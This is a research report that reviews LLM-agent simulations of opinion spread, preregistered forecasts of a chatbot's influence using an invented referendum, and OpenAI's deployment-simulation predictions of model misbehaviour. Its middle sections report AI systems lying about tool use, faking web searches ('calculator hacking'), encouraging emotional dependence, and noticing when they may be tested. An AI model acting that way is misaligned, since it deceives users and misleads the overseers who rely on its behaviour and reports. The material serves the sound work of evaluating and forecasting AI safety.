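These formulas don't represent the content of an argument, so a good point and a bad one from the same contact have the same effect. Language-model agents, which are simulated people whose words and choices come from a language model, can respond to that content. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) has a design close to what a developer would need, because some of its agents are assigned to persuade the others. A simulation of this kind has seven steps.

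1. The researchers write a profile for each simulated person. It can be one sentence about their stance, or the age, background and personality scores of a real survey participant.
2. They usually give each person a memory. As Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, describe it, the program stores past events as text and retrieves the ones that seem most relevant, recent or important.
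3. They connect the people in a network. *Belief Cascades* uses the pattern of connections from five real Twitter networks of 18 to 42 accounts, without the users' identities or tweets.
4. In each round, every person sees a short feed, partly from accounts they follow and partly from others that the program selects.
5. The language model writes a reason for each person's next move and then picks from nine actions, such as posting, commenting, reposting or doing nothing.
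6. The program measures each person's opinion with a question that has seven possible answers. It takes the probability *p*ₖ that the language model gives to each answer *k* and computes Σ *p*ₖ(*k* − 1)/6, which runs from 0 to 1. Someone split evenly between answers 5 and 6 scores 0.75.
7. The program repeats steps 4 to 6, here for ten rounds, and then the researchers run the whole simulation again with other settings. They made 4,400 runs with four language models and 55 policy statements.

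A developer would simulate a chatbot as a persuader, an agent whose opinion the program holds fixed. With one persuader, between 69 and 83 per cent of the other agents in the four sparser networks moved noticeably towards it, but only 22 to 52 per cent did in the densest network. When the researchers added a second persuader on the opposite side, agents in the densest network instead moved more towards the first persuader than agents in the other networks did. Final opinions also ended up much closer to the answer the language model gave when asked the question without a profile, feed or network. A developer who simulated a contest between two campaigns this way could end up measuring the opinions of its language model.

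The program also recorded whether each agent saw the persuader's own posts or another agent's version of them. Second-hand posts had a smaller but measurable association with changes of opinion. A developer could use data like this to estimate the spillover rate *r*, but the study had no human participants, so nobody knows whether the estimate would hold for people.

Both kinds of simulation can produce a predicted average opinion for each step, the spread of opinions around it, and separate averages for users and their contacts. A developer could check these with repeated surveys. Language-model agents also produce posts and reposts, which a developer could compare with the volume and subject of real ones. But the agents in *Belief Cascades* rarely wrote that they had changed their minds, even when the question in step 6 showed that they had. If people are like this too, posts are a poor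 substitute for a survey, and each needs its own prediction. (OpenAI's replays of real conversations with a new model are a different kind of simulation. They predict what the model will do, not how opinions spread.)

### Do simulated answers match human ones?

The best evidence that simulations match people comes from Hewitt and colleagues (2024), who used language models to estimate the effects in 70 preregistered survey experiments. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of about 0.85 between the simulated and real effects, where 1 would be a perfect match in ranking and proportion. It also cites a review of 53 comparisons between language models and human participants, in which Hewitt and colleagues' study was the only one that both used experiments new to the models and compared the models' predictions with human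 predictions.

A larger test by Cui and colleagues, on 156 experiments in psychology and management, was less favourable. The correlation was about 0.5. The simulations reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81 per cent of the main effects, but also produced significant effects in up to 83 per cent of the cases where people showed none. On socially sensitive subjects such as race and gender, which many political arguments are about, the success rate fell from 77 per cent to 42 per cent.

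In both studies, the simulated effects were larger on average than the real ones. The correlation between them can still be high, because correlation ignores scale. If every simulated effect were three times the real one, the correlation would be 1. A developer could use such a simulation to choose the less persuasive of two versions of a product, but not to show that either stays under a limit.

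Models can also predict the answers of particular people. Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 people, built a simulated version of each from the interview, and compared its survey answers with the person's own. People do not answer the same way twice, so the researchers divided the simulation's accuracy by the person's accuracy in repeating their own answers two weeks later. The result was 85 per cent. (If someone repeats 80 per cent of their answers and the simulation matches 68 per cent of them, the score is 85.)

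To simulate persuasion, though, a model has to predict when people change their minds after hearing someone else. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested this on a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite replies and mark the ones that changed their view. They used 3,016 pairs of replies, each pair containing one that changed the poster's view and one to the same post that did not. Eight language models played the poster and judged each reply separately. The models were right between 54 and 59 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

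The models also erred in opposite directions. The error rates that Chen and colleagues report imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80 per cent of the replies and GLM-4.7 about 33 per cent. The test was designed so that the real posters had accepted exactly half. A developer who simulated a population with Gemini would therefore find people easier to persuade than they are, and one who used GLM would find them harder to persuade. People were more likely to accept replies that brought in something new, while the models were more likely to accept replies that stayed close to the original post.

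This is a hard test. Even people may find it difficult to guess which reply persuaded a stranger, and some posters may have changed their minds without marking the reply. But the opposite biases are a serious problem whatever their cause, because an ordinary choice of model more than doubles the number of people who are persuaded.

*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) compared how language models and people respond to peer pressure. In an earlier study, people had rated a statement about immigration or oil, seen how others rated it, and had a chance to change their rating. The researchers gave 12 language models the background and personality scores of 341 of these participants and took them through the same stages. The models changed their ratings more than the people did. For 11 of the 12 models, the changes also followed the peers' average more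 closely than people's did, and the difference was statistically significant for eight of them.

All 12 were open models that the researchers could run on their own machines, some of them very small, and the profiles were less detailed than Park and colleagues' interviews. A stronger model with a richer profile may do better. The error is still a problem for this use, because a simulation whose people conform too readily will exaggerate how far an opinion spreads.

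### From individuals to a population

Even a model that predicted individuals well could get the population badly wrong. The sociologist Mark Granovetter illustrated this in 1978 with an example about people deciding whether to join a riot, which applies equally to rumours. Suppose 100 people will each repeat a claim once enough others have. The first needs nobody else, the second needs one other person, the third needs two, and so on up to the last, who needs 99. Everyone ends up repeating the claim. Now suppose a simulation has 99 of these people exactly right but wrongly has the second person needing two others. Only the first person repeats the claim in the simulation, so it predicts one person instead of 100.

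Most real errors will be less extreme, but they still grow as people influence each other. If the true spillover rate *r* is 0.6, the total effect is 2.5 times the direct effect. A simulation with slightly too much conformity might put *r* at 0.75, which makes the total 4 times the direct effect. Overestimating *r* by 25 per cent therefore overestimates the total effect by 60 per cent.

Taillandier and colleagues call this problem the "Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap". They point out that errors can also shrink differences between people instead of magnifying them, if the language model pulls every simulated person towards its own default answer. This is harder to notice because the simulation gives similar results in every run and so looks reliable.

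Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, found both kinds. They had ten simulated people discuss subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds. In each round, everyone read the previous round's statements, wrote a new one, and then answered the same six survey questions, which gave a score from −1 to 1. They repeated this with six language models. For comparison, they also had some of the groups answer the survey for 20 rounds without any discussion. At the start, the standard deviation of the scores, a measure of how much people disagreed, was 0.47.

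| Language model | Disagreement after discussion | Disagreement without discussion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

With Claude Opus 5, the simulated people reached about the same level of agreement with or without discussion, so discussion had little effect. Running only the discussion would have given the false impression that they had persuaded each other. With Claude Sonnet 5, discussion left them further apart than they were without it. Every group had the same profiles, questions and rules, so the differences between groups come from the language model. The groups were small, and the researchers ran each condition only three to five times. But the models ranked in nearly the same order on a second subject, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

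Berjawi and colleagues provide the most favourable evidence about populations and, unlike most such studies, compare their simulation with real data. They copied two Twitter networks, one of about 700 accounts discussing COVID-19 and another of about 500 discussing the 2020 American election. They gave each simulated user traits extracted from the real user's tweets, then ran the simulation through the last 30 per cent of the period without further data. The simulation's average error per user, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.150 for COVID-19 and 0.121 for the election, less than half the error of the best classical formula.

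There are reasons to discount this result. The study measures "opinions" by the positive or negative tone of a user's tweets, but someone can tweet angrily in support of a candidate. The researchers chose each method's settings based on how well it did in the test period, so the test is less independent than it seems. The language model, Mistral-7B, came out in 2023 and may have learned from its training data how both stories ended. The simulation was also less accurate about the population than about individuals. Its estimate of the variance of opinions was off by about 0.11, a large error given that opinions spread evenly over the whole scale would have a variance of only 0.33.

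Most studies have not compared their simulations with real data at all. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed 35 simulations with language-model agents. Fifteen were validated only subjectively, for example by asking people or another language model whether the behaviour seemed believable. None of the 35 included the sensitivity analysis that Larooij and Törnberg consider necessary, and most relied on a single run.

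The review also criticizes the better studies of simulated social media. Researchers usually want to know how an algorithm affects the way people interact, but they often check only whether the simulated posts read like real ones. Researchers could easily make the same mistake with persuasion, since fluent and plausible conversations are very weak evidence of how many people change their minds. The review covers work up to March 2025, and practice has improved somewhat since then. For example, Berjawi and colleagues ran each version of their simulation 15 times.

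### Changing things that should not matter

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether results survive changes that should make no difference. Two copies of a language model played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. Each copy was given a profile of a strategic player who wants the highest payoff, and the profile was written as a paragraph, bullet points or a table.

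With GPT-5.2, players whose profile was a bulleted list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than those with a paragraph. The gap was about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 with DeepSeek-V3.2. A researcher who tested only DeepSeek-V3.2 would have concluded that the format doesn't matter.

A two-player game may be unusually sensitive, because one betrayal makes another more likely. The same researchers also simulated 100 people discussing AI regulation on a social network, where the effects were much smaller. Doubling the number of posts in each person's feed raised the share of interactions that were between people on the same side from 54 to 57 per cent, and changing how much people remembered had no significant effect. But the simulated people could not change their opinions, so this test does not show how fragile a simulation of persuasion would be.

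Ye and colleagues propose that the amount of testing should depend on what a researcher wants to claim. If the simulation is only used to suggest an idea for further study, the researcher need only show that the result does not depend on a single prompt, run or model. An explanation of why something happens in society needs more testing. Claims about policies and interventions need the most, because people may take the simulated effect as a forecast for the real world. A developer who says that a product's influence will stay below a limit is making this last kind of claim.

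The developer would therefore state the claim first, then vary the language model, the wording and format of the profiles, the network and the feed, and report whether the predicted influence ever exceeds the limit. The exact number can vary as long as the conclusion holds. If it fails only when the developer changes the network, the claim may still hold for some kinds of population. If it fails when the developer changes a profile from a paragraph to a list, the result reflects the software more than society. This is a lot of work but feasible. Ten design choices with three versions each, varied one at a time on four models with 30 runs, come to 3,600 runs, fewer than *Belief Cascades* used.

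Passing such an audit shows only that the result is stable. A simulation that pulls everyone towards a default answer could pass easily, especially if the models share that default. Chen and colleagues found that language models agreed with each other much more than any of them agreed with people, so agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right.

### When a simulated answer counts as evidence

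Hullman and colleagues set out two conditions under which a researcher can use simulated answers in place of human ones. The first is that the model's training data must not include the cases used to test it. Otherwise the model may have memorized the results, which would make its score too high. The results of a future release cannot be in the training data, but the past cases that a developer cites as a track record easily can be, so the developer should choose cases that took place after the model's training ended.

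The second condition is that the model's errors must not be related to what the researcher is comparing. Suppose a chatbot raises its users' support for a policy by 2 points on a 100-point scale, and a simulation puts users 1 point too high and non-users 1 point too low. The simulation's average error is zero and it is never off by more than a point, but it gives an effect of 4 points, twice the true value. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which labels from a language model were 90 per cent accurate, yet an analysis using them gave estimates about 30 per cent off, and its 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time.

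Without human data on the same question, it is very hard to show that the second condition holds, and a researcher with enough of that data hardly needs the simulation. Hullman and colleagues prefer to combine human data with model predictions. The researcher collects answers from a smaller group of people, has the model predict those answers, and uses the difference to correct a much larger set of predictions. If 500 people average 52, the model's predictions for them average 56, and its predictions for 50,000 others average 57, the corrected estimate is 57 − 4 = 53. This method works even if the model is inaccurate, provided that the 500 people come from the same population as the rest.

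Adding simulated decisions to human ones has so far improved precision only slightly. In one study, 10,000 human decisions combined with 100,000 simulated ones gave about the same precision as 11,275 human decisions alone. A developer could use this method before release to measure how a conversation affects a person. It cannot correct a prediction about a whole population in the same way, because no population has used the product yet.

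Anthis and colleagues called simulation a promising research method in 2025, and it has advantages for studying persuasion. Researchers can find confusing questions before they pay participants, and can choose the most interesting of hundreds of messages to test on people. If a simulated result is wrong, they will find out in the human experiment and will have wasted some effort. In a safety case, however, the simulated result isn't tested on a human population until the AI is released.

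Taillandier and colleagues similarly consider language-model agents useful for games and, with some checks, for exploring ideas, but they call precise numerical forecasts "Methodologically Unsupported" for models that run without other constraints. They are more hopeful about putting language models inside an explicit agent-based model, where stated rules govern parts of the process. For example, a developer might let the language model decide how someone responds to an argument, but use measured rates for how often people discuss politics. They warn, however, that a rigorous framework can make an unvalidated part seem more credible than it is.

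### Which outputs the evidence supports

The strongest support is for using simulations to rank messages or product versions by persuasiveness, and it comes mainly from the 70 survey experiments. If two versions differ a lot, a simulation will probably identify the more persuasive one, but it could easily put two similar versions in the wrong order. This evidence covers how individuals respond to a message, and no study has shown that simulations correctly rank products by their effect on a population.

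Simulations also get the direction of an effect right more often than not, at least when the effect is large. Hullman and colleagues describe a study in which a simulation predicted the correct sign for 10 of 12 effects, and both failures were among the smaller ones. The direction is hardly in doubt for a chatbot instructed to argue for one side. Predicting it would be more useful for an ordinary assistant, whose influence could go either way. But that influence is probably small, and simulations often show effects where people show none.

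The evidence does not support using the predicted size of an effect without correction, and claim 1 of the safety case depends on that size. A simulated effect below the limit does not show that the real effect is safe. Simulations exaggerate effects on average, but not in every case, and models like GLM-4.7 reject many arguments that persuaded real people. A simulation can also make a population too uniform. It would then miss a case in which a chatbot pushes two groups in opposite directions while the average hardly changes.

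The evidence that these simulations match people is weakest for timing. Most of them run in rounds with no fixed length in days, so a developer cannot count rounds to learn whether a shift will appear within three weeks or three months. Berjawi and colleagues used real days, but they predicted the tone of tweets, and no AI system in their study was trying to influence anyone.

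## How does a simulation result become a prediction that can fail?

A simulation result becomes a prediction that can fail once the developer writes down, before release, what it will measure and which measurements would prove the simulation wrong. A prediction such as "we expect the chatbot to have a limited effect on public debate" is too vague to fail, because the developer can defend it whatever happens. OpenAI has published stricter predictions about how often a new model would misbehave, and some of them failed.

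### What the developer has to write down

A registered prediction has to fix seven things, and the vague sentence leaves all of them open.

| What the developer must fix | What "limited effect on public debate" leaves open |
|---|---|
| Signal: the quantity to measure | "Debate" could mean votes, survey answers, news coverage or the tone of posts |
| Population: the people it covers | All adults, all users, or only users who talk about politics |
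| Time window: when measurement starts and ends | The effect may be large in the first week and small six months later |
| Predicted range: the lowest and highest values expected | "Limited" has no number |
| Instrument: the exact survey question, or the program that grades texts | The developer can choose a question after seeing the answers to several |
| Comparison group: people who show what would have happened without the system | The developer can put any change down to the news |
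| Failing result: the values that would count against the prediction | No value counts against it |

One gap can undo the other six. Suppose a developer fixes everything except the survey question, asks five different questions and reports the one that fits best. If a false prediction has a 20 per cent chance of fitting any one question by luck, and the answers are independent, the chance that at least one fits is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. (Answers to similar questions tend to move together, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 20 per cent.)

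### A referendum with invented numbers

The following example and its numbers are invented. A country with 50 million adults is about to hold a referendum, and a developer wants to release a new chatbot there. The developer expects 30 per cent of adults to use the chatbot and 10 per cent of those users to discuss the referendum with it within a month. Such a conversation raises a person's support for the proposal by an average of 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and 40 per cent of that shift remains a month later.

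| Group | People | Average shift a month later (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Users who discussed the referendum | 1.5 million | 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 |
| All users | 15 million | 1.2 × 0.1 = 0.12 |
| All adults, without spillover | 50 million | 0.12 × 0.3 = 0.036 |
| All adults, with spillover | 50 million | 0.036 to 0.144 |

The last row comes from the social simulation, which estimates that spillover multiplies the direct effect by 1 to 4. This range corresponds to a spillover rate *r* between 0 and 0.75 in the earlier formula, 1/(1 − *r*).

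Every row describes the same influence. A developer who wants to reassure people can quote 0.036 points, while a critic can quote the 3 points measured straight after a conversation, which is 83 times as much. Neither would be lying, so the registration has to specify the population.

All adults can vote in the referendum, so the last row matters most for the result. But detecting a shift of 0.144 points would take a very large survey. The developer therefore registers a prediction for the people who discussed the referendum, whose expected shift is largest, although this prediction leaves out spillover.

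The developer thinks the immediate shift could be anywhere from 1.5 to 5 points. With 40 per cent of the shift remaining a month later, the predicted range is 0.6 to 2.0 points. The developer sets the harm limit, the largest influence it considers tolerable, at 3.0 points. To reach that limit after a month, a chatbot would have to shift opinions by 7.5 points during the conversation, which is not far below the 9 points that models averaged when researchers told them to persuade.

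| Item | What the developer registers |
|---|---|
| Signal | Mean support for the proposal, from 0 to 100 |
| Population | Users who discuss the referendum with the chatbot in the first month after release |
| Time window | 28 to 35 days after each person's first such conversation |
| Predicted range | 0.6 to 2.0 points towards "yes" |
| Instrument | One survey question with fixed wording, and a fixed program that decides which conversations are about the referendum |
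| Comparison group | Holdout users without the new chatbot who were equally interested in the referendum before release |
| Failing result | An estimate below 0.6 or above 2.0; the harm limit is 3.0 in either direction |

Small changes to these entries would change the verdict. For example, if the survey company contacted people on the day of their conversation instead of a month later, it would find a shift of 3.0 points, and the chatbot would appear to have reached the harm limit even though everything had gone as predicted.

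The comparison group is just as easy to get wrong. Holdout users may still have the developer's old chatbot, and if that chatbot produces a shift of 0.5 points, the survey will show a difference of 0.7 instead of 1.2. Both figures are correct, but 1.2 is the new chatbot's full influence and 0.7 is only what it adds to the old one's. The developer has to decide beforehand which of the two it is predicting.

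The prediction can also fail without any sign of harm. An estimate of 0.2 points would mean that the developer's central estimate was six times too high, which would also cast doubt on the spillover figures from the same simulation. An estimate of 2.5 would be below the harm limit but still outside the predicted range. If the registration includes only the harm limit, the developer can describe both results as a success.

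Surveys have a margin of error, so the registration must also say how to treat unclear results. A survey might estimate 1.8 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.0 to 2.6. If the developer has promised only that this interval will overlap the predicted range, it can make success almost certain by surveying very few people, because the interval will then be wide enough to overlap almost any range. A better rule requires the estimate itself to fall within the predicted range and sets a minimum sample size.

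A very wide range has a similar effect. A prediction of 0 to 10 points would be correct for nearly any outcome, and a board could have guessed as much on its own. The range of 0.6 to 2.0 excludes zero, so the prediction conflicts with the simple guess that conversations with the chatbot have no lasting effect.

### OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used a method they call deployment simulation to predict how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking would misbehave in ChatGPT. This is the nearest real precedent, though it concerns a chatbot's replies rather than its users' opinions.

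1. They took a random sample of real conversations with the previous model and removed details that could identify the users.
2. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply.
3. Another language model, with fixed instructions, checked each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassment, invented facts and lies about using a tool. The share of replies it flagged became the prediction.
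4. After release, they ran the same checks on real conversations with the new model.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They registered predictions only for GPT-5.4. For the earlier releases, they worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted.

The GPT-5.4 registration fixed most of the seven items. The signal was flagged replies per 100,000, and the time window ran from 7 to 21 days after release. The population was conversations from users who let OpenAI use them to improve its models, excluding business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with files. Williams and colleagues predicted a single rate for each kind of misbehaviour instead of a range, so they judged whether a prediction had failed by comparing it with two rival forecasts. One was that the new model would misbehave as often as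 the previous one. The other used rates estimated from OpenAI's usual safety tests, which use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.

They scored all the forecasts with the same formula. If the predicted rate is *p*, and *K* of *N* replies turn out to contain the misbehaviour, the score is

−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*

A lower score is better because it means the observed count was less surprising under the forecast. In "calculator hacking", for example, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, the previous model's rate was 11.0, and the real rate was 35.2. The scores, multiplied by 100,000 for readability, are 388 for the simulation and 332 for the previous rate. A perfect forecast would have scored 315.

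Williams and colleagues also registered a prediction that nothing new would appear, which is hard to make precise because someone can always say that the search wasn't thorough enough. They specified that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003 per cent of replies. In 700,000 conversations, a behaviour at that rate should turn up about 20 times, with at most a 0.5 per cent chance of turning up fewer than 10 times. They assumed that their search would find anything that occurred at least 10 times, and they found nothing new. A developer who expects a chatbot to have no influence could similarly name the smallest shift that its survey would reliably detect.

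### How the forecasts did

The simulation correctly predicted a rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92 per cent) where the real rate of banned content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 7 of 13 (54 per cent) for the usual tests. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, and the others are reconstructions after the event. Three of the usual tests' six failures were about extremist content. The tests had found no such content from any of the models, so they gave no direction, which Williams and colleagues counted as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the usual tests in 7 of 10, so its lead was much smaller.

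Across 60 predictions for three releases, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of that correlation comes from lasting differences between kinds of misbehaviour, since invented facts are always far more common than extremist propaganda. For the 20 GPT-5.4 rates that Williams and colleagues published, the correlation between the simulation's predictions and the real rates is about 0.88. Using the previous model's rates as the predictions, which OpenAI could have done without a simulation, gives about 0.87.

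The registered test confirms that the simulation had no clear advantage over last time's rates. The simulation was closer to the real rate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse, with a *p*-value of 0.66. If neither forecast had an advantage, a result at least as favourable to the simulation would occur by chance about 66 per cent of the time. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer in 8 of 11 cases. This is encouraging because developers most need to know about large changes, but before release nobody knows which rates will change.

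The average combines a clear success with some bad failures. GPT-5.2 lied about its tools in 65 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted 198 for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 207. Someone who assumed the rate would stay the same would have missed this threefold increase. For calculator hacking, however, the prediction was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the software they used for replays and the software that runs ChatGPT. They estimate that the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 without those differences.

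*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's post about the research, gives a median error of 1.5 times, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. It also warns that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

The kind of misbehaviour closest to influence is "emotional reliance", which covers replies that encourage harmful dependency or manipulate the user. The simulation predicted 10.6 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 32.1, about three times as high. The previous model's rate of 12.6 would have been a closer estimate.

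### When the prediction was fixed

Williams and colleagues filed their first predictions on 6 March 2026 with the Open Science Framework, a public website for registering research plans. They say this was before GPT-5.4's release, although OpenAI dated the model's system card, the safety report that comes with a release, 5 March. They then improved the simulation and filed new predictions on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the results until 21 April, so they could not have adjusted the new predictions to fit. After seeing the results, they found and corrected two errors. One was entering GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the earlier rates look like a worse forecast than they were.

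They published the test results for all three versions. A small *p*-value is evidence that the simulation was better than the rival forecast.

| Version | *p*-value against last time's rates | *p*-value against the usual tests |
|---|---|---|
| Filed on 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Filed on 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing the results | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The April predictions are a fair test of the improved method, but they came too late to help decide whether to release GPT-5.4, which people had already been using for six weeks. Only the March version could have informed that decision, and it did not clearly beat either rival. For a safety case, therefore, the developer must complete the registration before release, including the software that produces the predictions. A developer who improves the simulation later can register the new version for the next release.

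The published version history is valuable because without it, readers would have seen only the corrected result, not how much the *p*-values had changed.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) contains both a precise forecast and a vague one. It predicts that 99.9534 per cent of the model's outputs will not break the harassment policy, so about 47 in 100,000 will. Williams and colleagues later measured 63. The comparison is rough because they had changed the simulation in the meantime, but it gives some idea of how far off the forecast was. The card also concludes that the release is "unlikely to produce very significant increases in disallowed or misaligned behavior". Lies about tools then more than tripled, but OpenAI could argue that the increase was not "very significant" because they still occur in only about 0.2 per cent of replies. The conclusion doesn't say how large an increase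 would count as "very significant", so this result can't prove it wrong.

A precise forecast can also become untestable if the measurement method changes. OpenAI had published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that the company could not fairly check them because it had changed its simulation software so much that later measurements were no longer comparable. The new card forecasts 8.6 harassing replies per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, far below the 63 measured for GPT-5.4. The model may have improved, but nobody can tell by how much because the software also changed. OpenAI had good reasons to improve its tools, but it could have kept a copy of the old ones and run both versions once. That would have tested the earlier forecasts and shown how much the new software changes the numbers.

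OpenAI still uses the method. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI staff, in which Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. OpenAI cautions that this result does not directly measure how safe the model is for outside users. Astra's written reasoning also showed awareness that it might be in a test in 9.6 per cent of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76 per cent of the original conversations, which came from a mix of models. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the forecast will be too optimistic.

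### From replies to opinions

A developer could reuse much of this procedure to predict influence. The rival forecasts are probably the most useful part. In the referendum example, one rival forecast would be that conversations leave no lasting shift, and another would be that the new chatbot has the same influence as the old one. A social simulation is expensive and takes a lot of work, and if it predicts no better than these guesses, the developer has no reason to rely on it.

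Replays can also supply some of the simulation's inputs. Old conversations show how often users bring up politics, and the new model's replies to them show how often it takes a side and how many factual claims it makes. But past conversations can't include questions about a referendum that nobody had announced, and people may use a better chatbot differently. An auditor without access to the company's records could use public conversations to register a rough rival prediction of what a model will say. When Williams and colleagues repeated their replays with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent private data.

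Another lesson is to predict each step separately. Williams and colleagues found that errors caused by their software sometimes partly cancelled out those caused by changes in what users asked. In the referendum example, suppose that 20 per cent of users discuss it instead of 10, but each conversation shifts opinions by 1.5 points instead of 3. The average shift among all users a month later is still 0.2 × 1.5 × 0.4, or 0.12 points, as predicted, although two of the three inputs are wrong by a factor of two. A developer who had also registered predictions for the share of users and the shift per conversation would notice both errors.

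Some parts of OpenAI's procedure don't carry over to measuring influence. OpenAI needed no comparison group, because whether a reply is harassing doesn't depend on outside events. It used the previous model's rate as a rival forecast, not as a measure of what would have happened without the new model. Influence does require a comparison, because it is the difference between what people believe and what they would have believed otherwise, and conversation records don't contain the latter. OpenAI could also check its predictions against hundreds of thousands of conversations already on its servers. To measure opinions, a developer has to find people who will answer a survey, and those who agree may differ from those who refuse.

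The replays also stop after one reply, before the user can answer. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated more turns in preliminary experiments. But they counted misbehaviour that is visible in a single reply, whereas a user may object to a chatbot's first argument and accept its third. The same reply can also persuade one person and irritate another, so even a developer who could perfectly predict what the chatbot says would not know what people then believe. OpenAI's results are therefore not evidence that a developer can predict how much a conversation shifts opinions or how far the shift spreads.

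They do give some idea of how large the errors can be, even when the developer has ample data and is predicting something fairly simple. With an error of 1.5 times, which is typical for OpenAI, the real shift in the referendum would be 0.8 or 1.8 points instead of 1.2, still within the forecast's range. If the developer underestimated the shift by as much as OpenAI underestimated emotional reliance, the real figure would be about 3.6 points, above the harm limit.

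## Which signals can be observed after release and traced to the system?

After release, a developer can measure how people use its system, how much AI-written text circulates, what users complain about and how people answer surveys. Only surveys measure opinions directly. To trace a change in opinion to the system, the developer also needs a comparison, usually with a holdout group, but that comparison hides any influence that passes from person to person.

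| Signal | What it measures | Who has the data | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage | Number, subject and outcome of conversations | The developer | Hours for the developer, months for outsiders |
| AI-written content | Public text that a detector flags, or typical AI wording in human speech | Anyone who can collect the text | Months to years |
| User reports | Complaints and accounts of experiences | The developer, or anyone if the posts are public | Days for a striking fault, months for a gradual change |
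| Opinions | Answers to survey questions | Whoever pays for the survey | At least a month, if the lasting effect matters |

### Usage

Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes how the company studies conversations with its model, Claude, without publishing them. Claude reads a random sample and answers the same questions about each conversation, such as what the user is working on. The program groups similar answers, drops any group with too few conversations or accounts, and reports only descriptions and counts. In 2026, researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each received results from about 250,000 conversations.

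Anthropic publishes similar totals for general use. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis in the newsletter Free Systems, used the totals from April and May 2026. Politics made up about 0.5 per cent of American conversations, the same share as home furnishing. Nearly half of the political conversations produced an explanation, and only 3 per cent ended in advice or a recommendation.

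Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, classed 3.9 per cent of 4.30 million conversations as political, almost eight times the share. Zu used a broader definition, including questions about benefits and help with official documents, and took the conversations from public collections, whose users may not be typical. A developer that registers a prediction about "the share of political conversations" therefore has to register its definition of "political" too.

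The main weakness of usage data is that it measures exposure, not influence. Zu warns against treating prompts as ready-made data on attitudes, because most people who bring politics to a chatbot want information or help with a text and don't state a position. The language model that analyzes the conversations also makes mistakes. Anthropic cautions that if a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one and the results will overstate the harm, so the question needs an option such as "nothing notable".

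Outsiders get the data late and have to trust the company's choice of what to publish. In August, Anthropic published its results from April and May. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) came out on 11 May and covered January to March. In Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel says of such reports, "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, a public platform that analyses real conversations to address this lack of independent evidence.

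Someone could also distort the counts by planting conversations. Anthropic considers this impractical, partly because the company reveals the sampling period only after a study, so an attacker would not know when to act. A developer that publishes a registered prediction before release gives up this protection, because the registration states the time window and the definition. The developer could instead file the registration with a regulator, or with a registry that keeps it sealed until the window closes.

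### AI-written content

In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) looked for AI-made text and images in the websites, X accounts and emails of 12,977 candidates in American elections from 2023 to 2025. The amount they detected rose significantly, and campaigns often did not disclose their use of AI. Their text detector needs at least 70 tokens (words or pieces of words), so they had to leave out shorter texts, which is a serious gap in the data from X.

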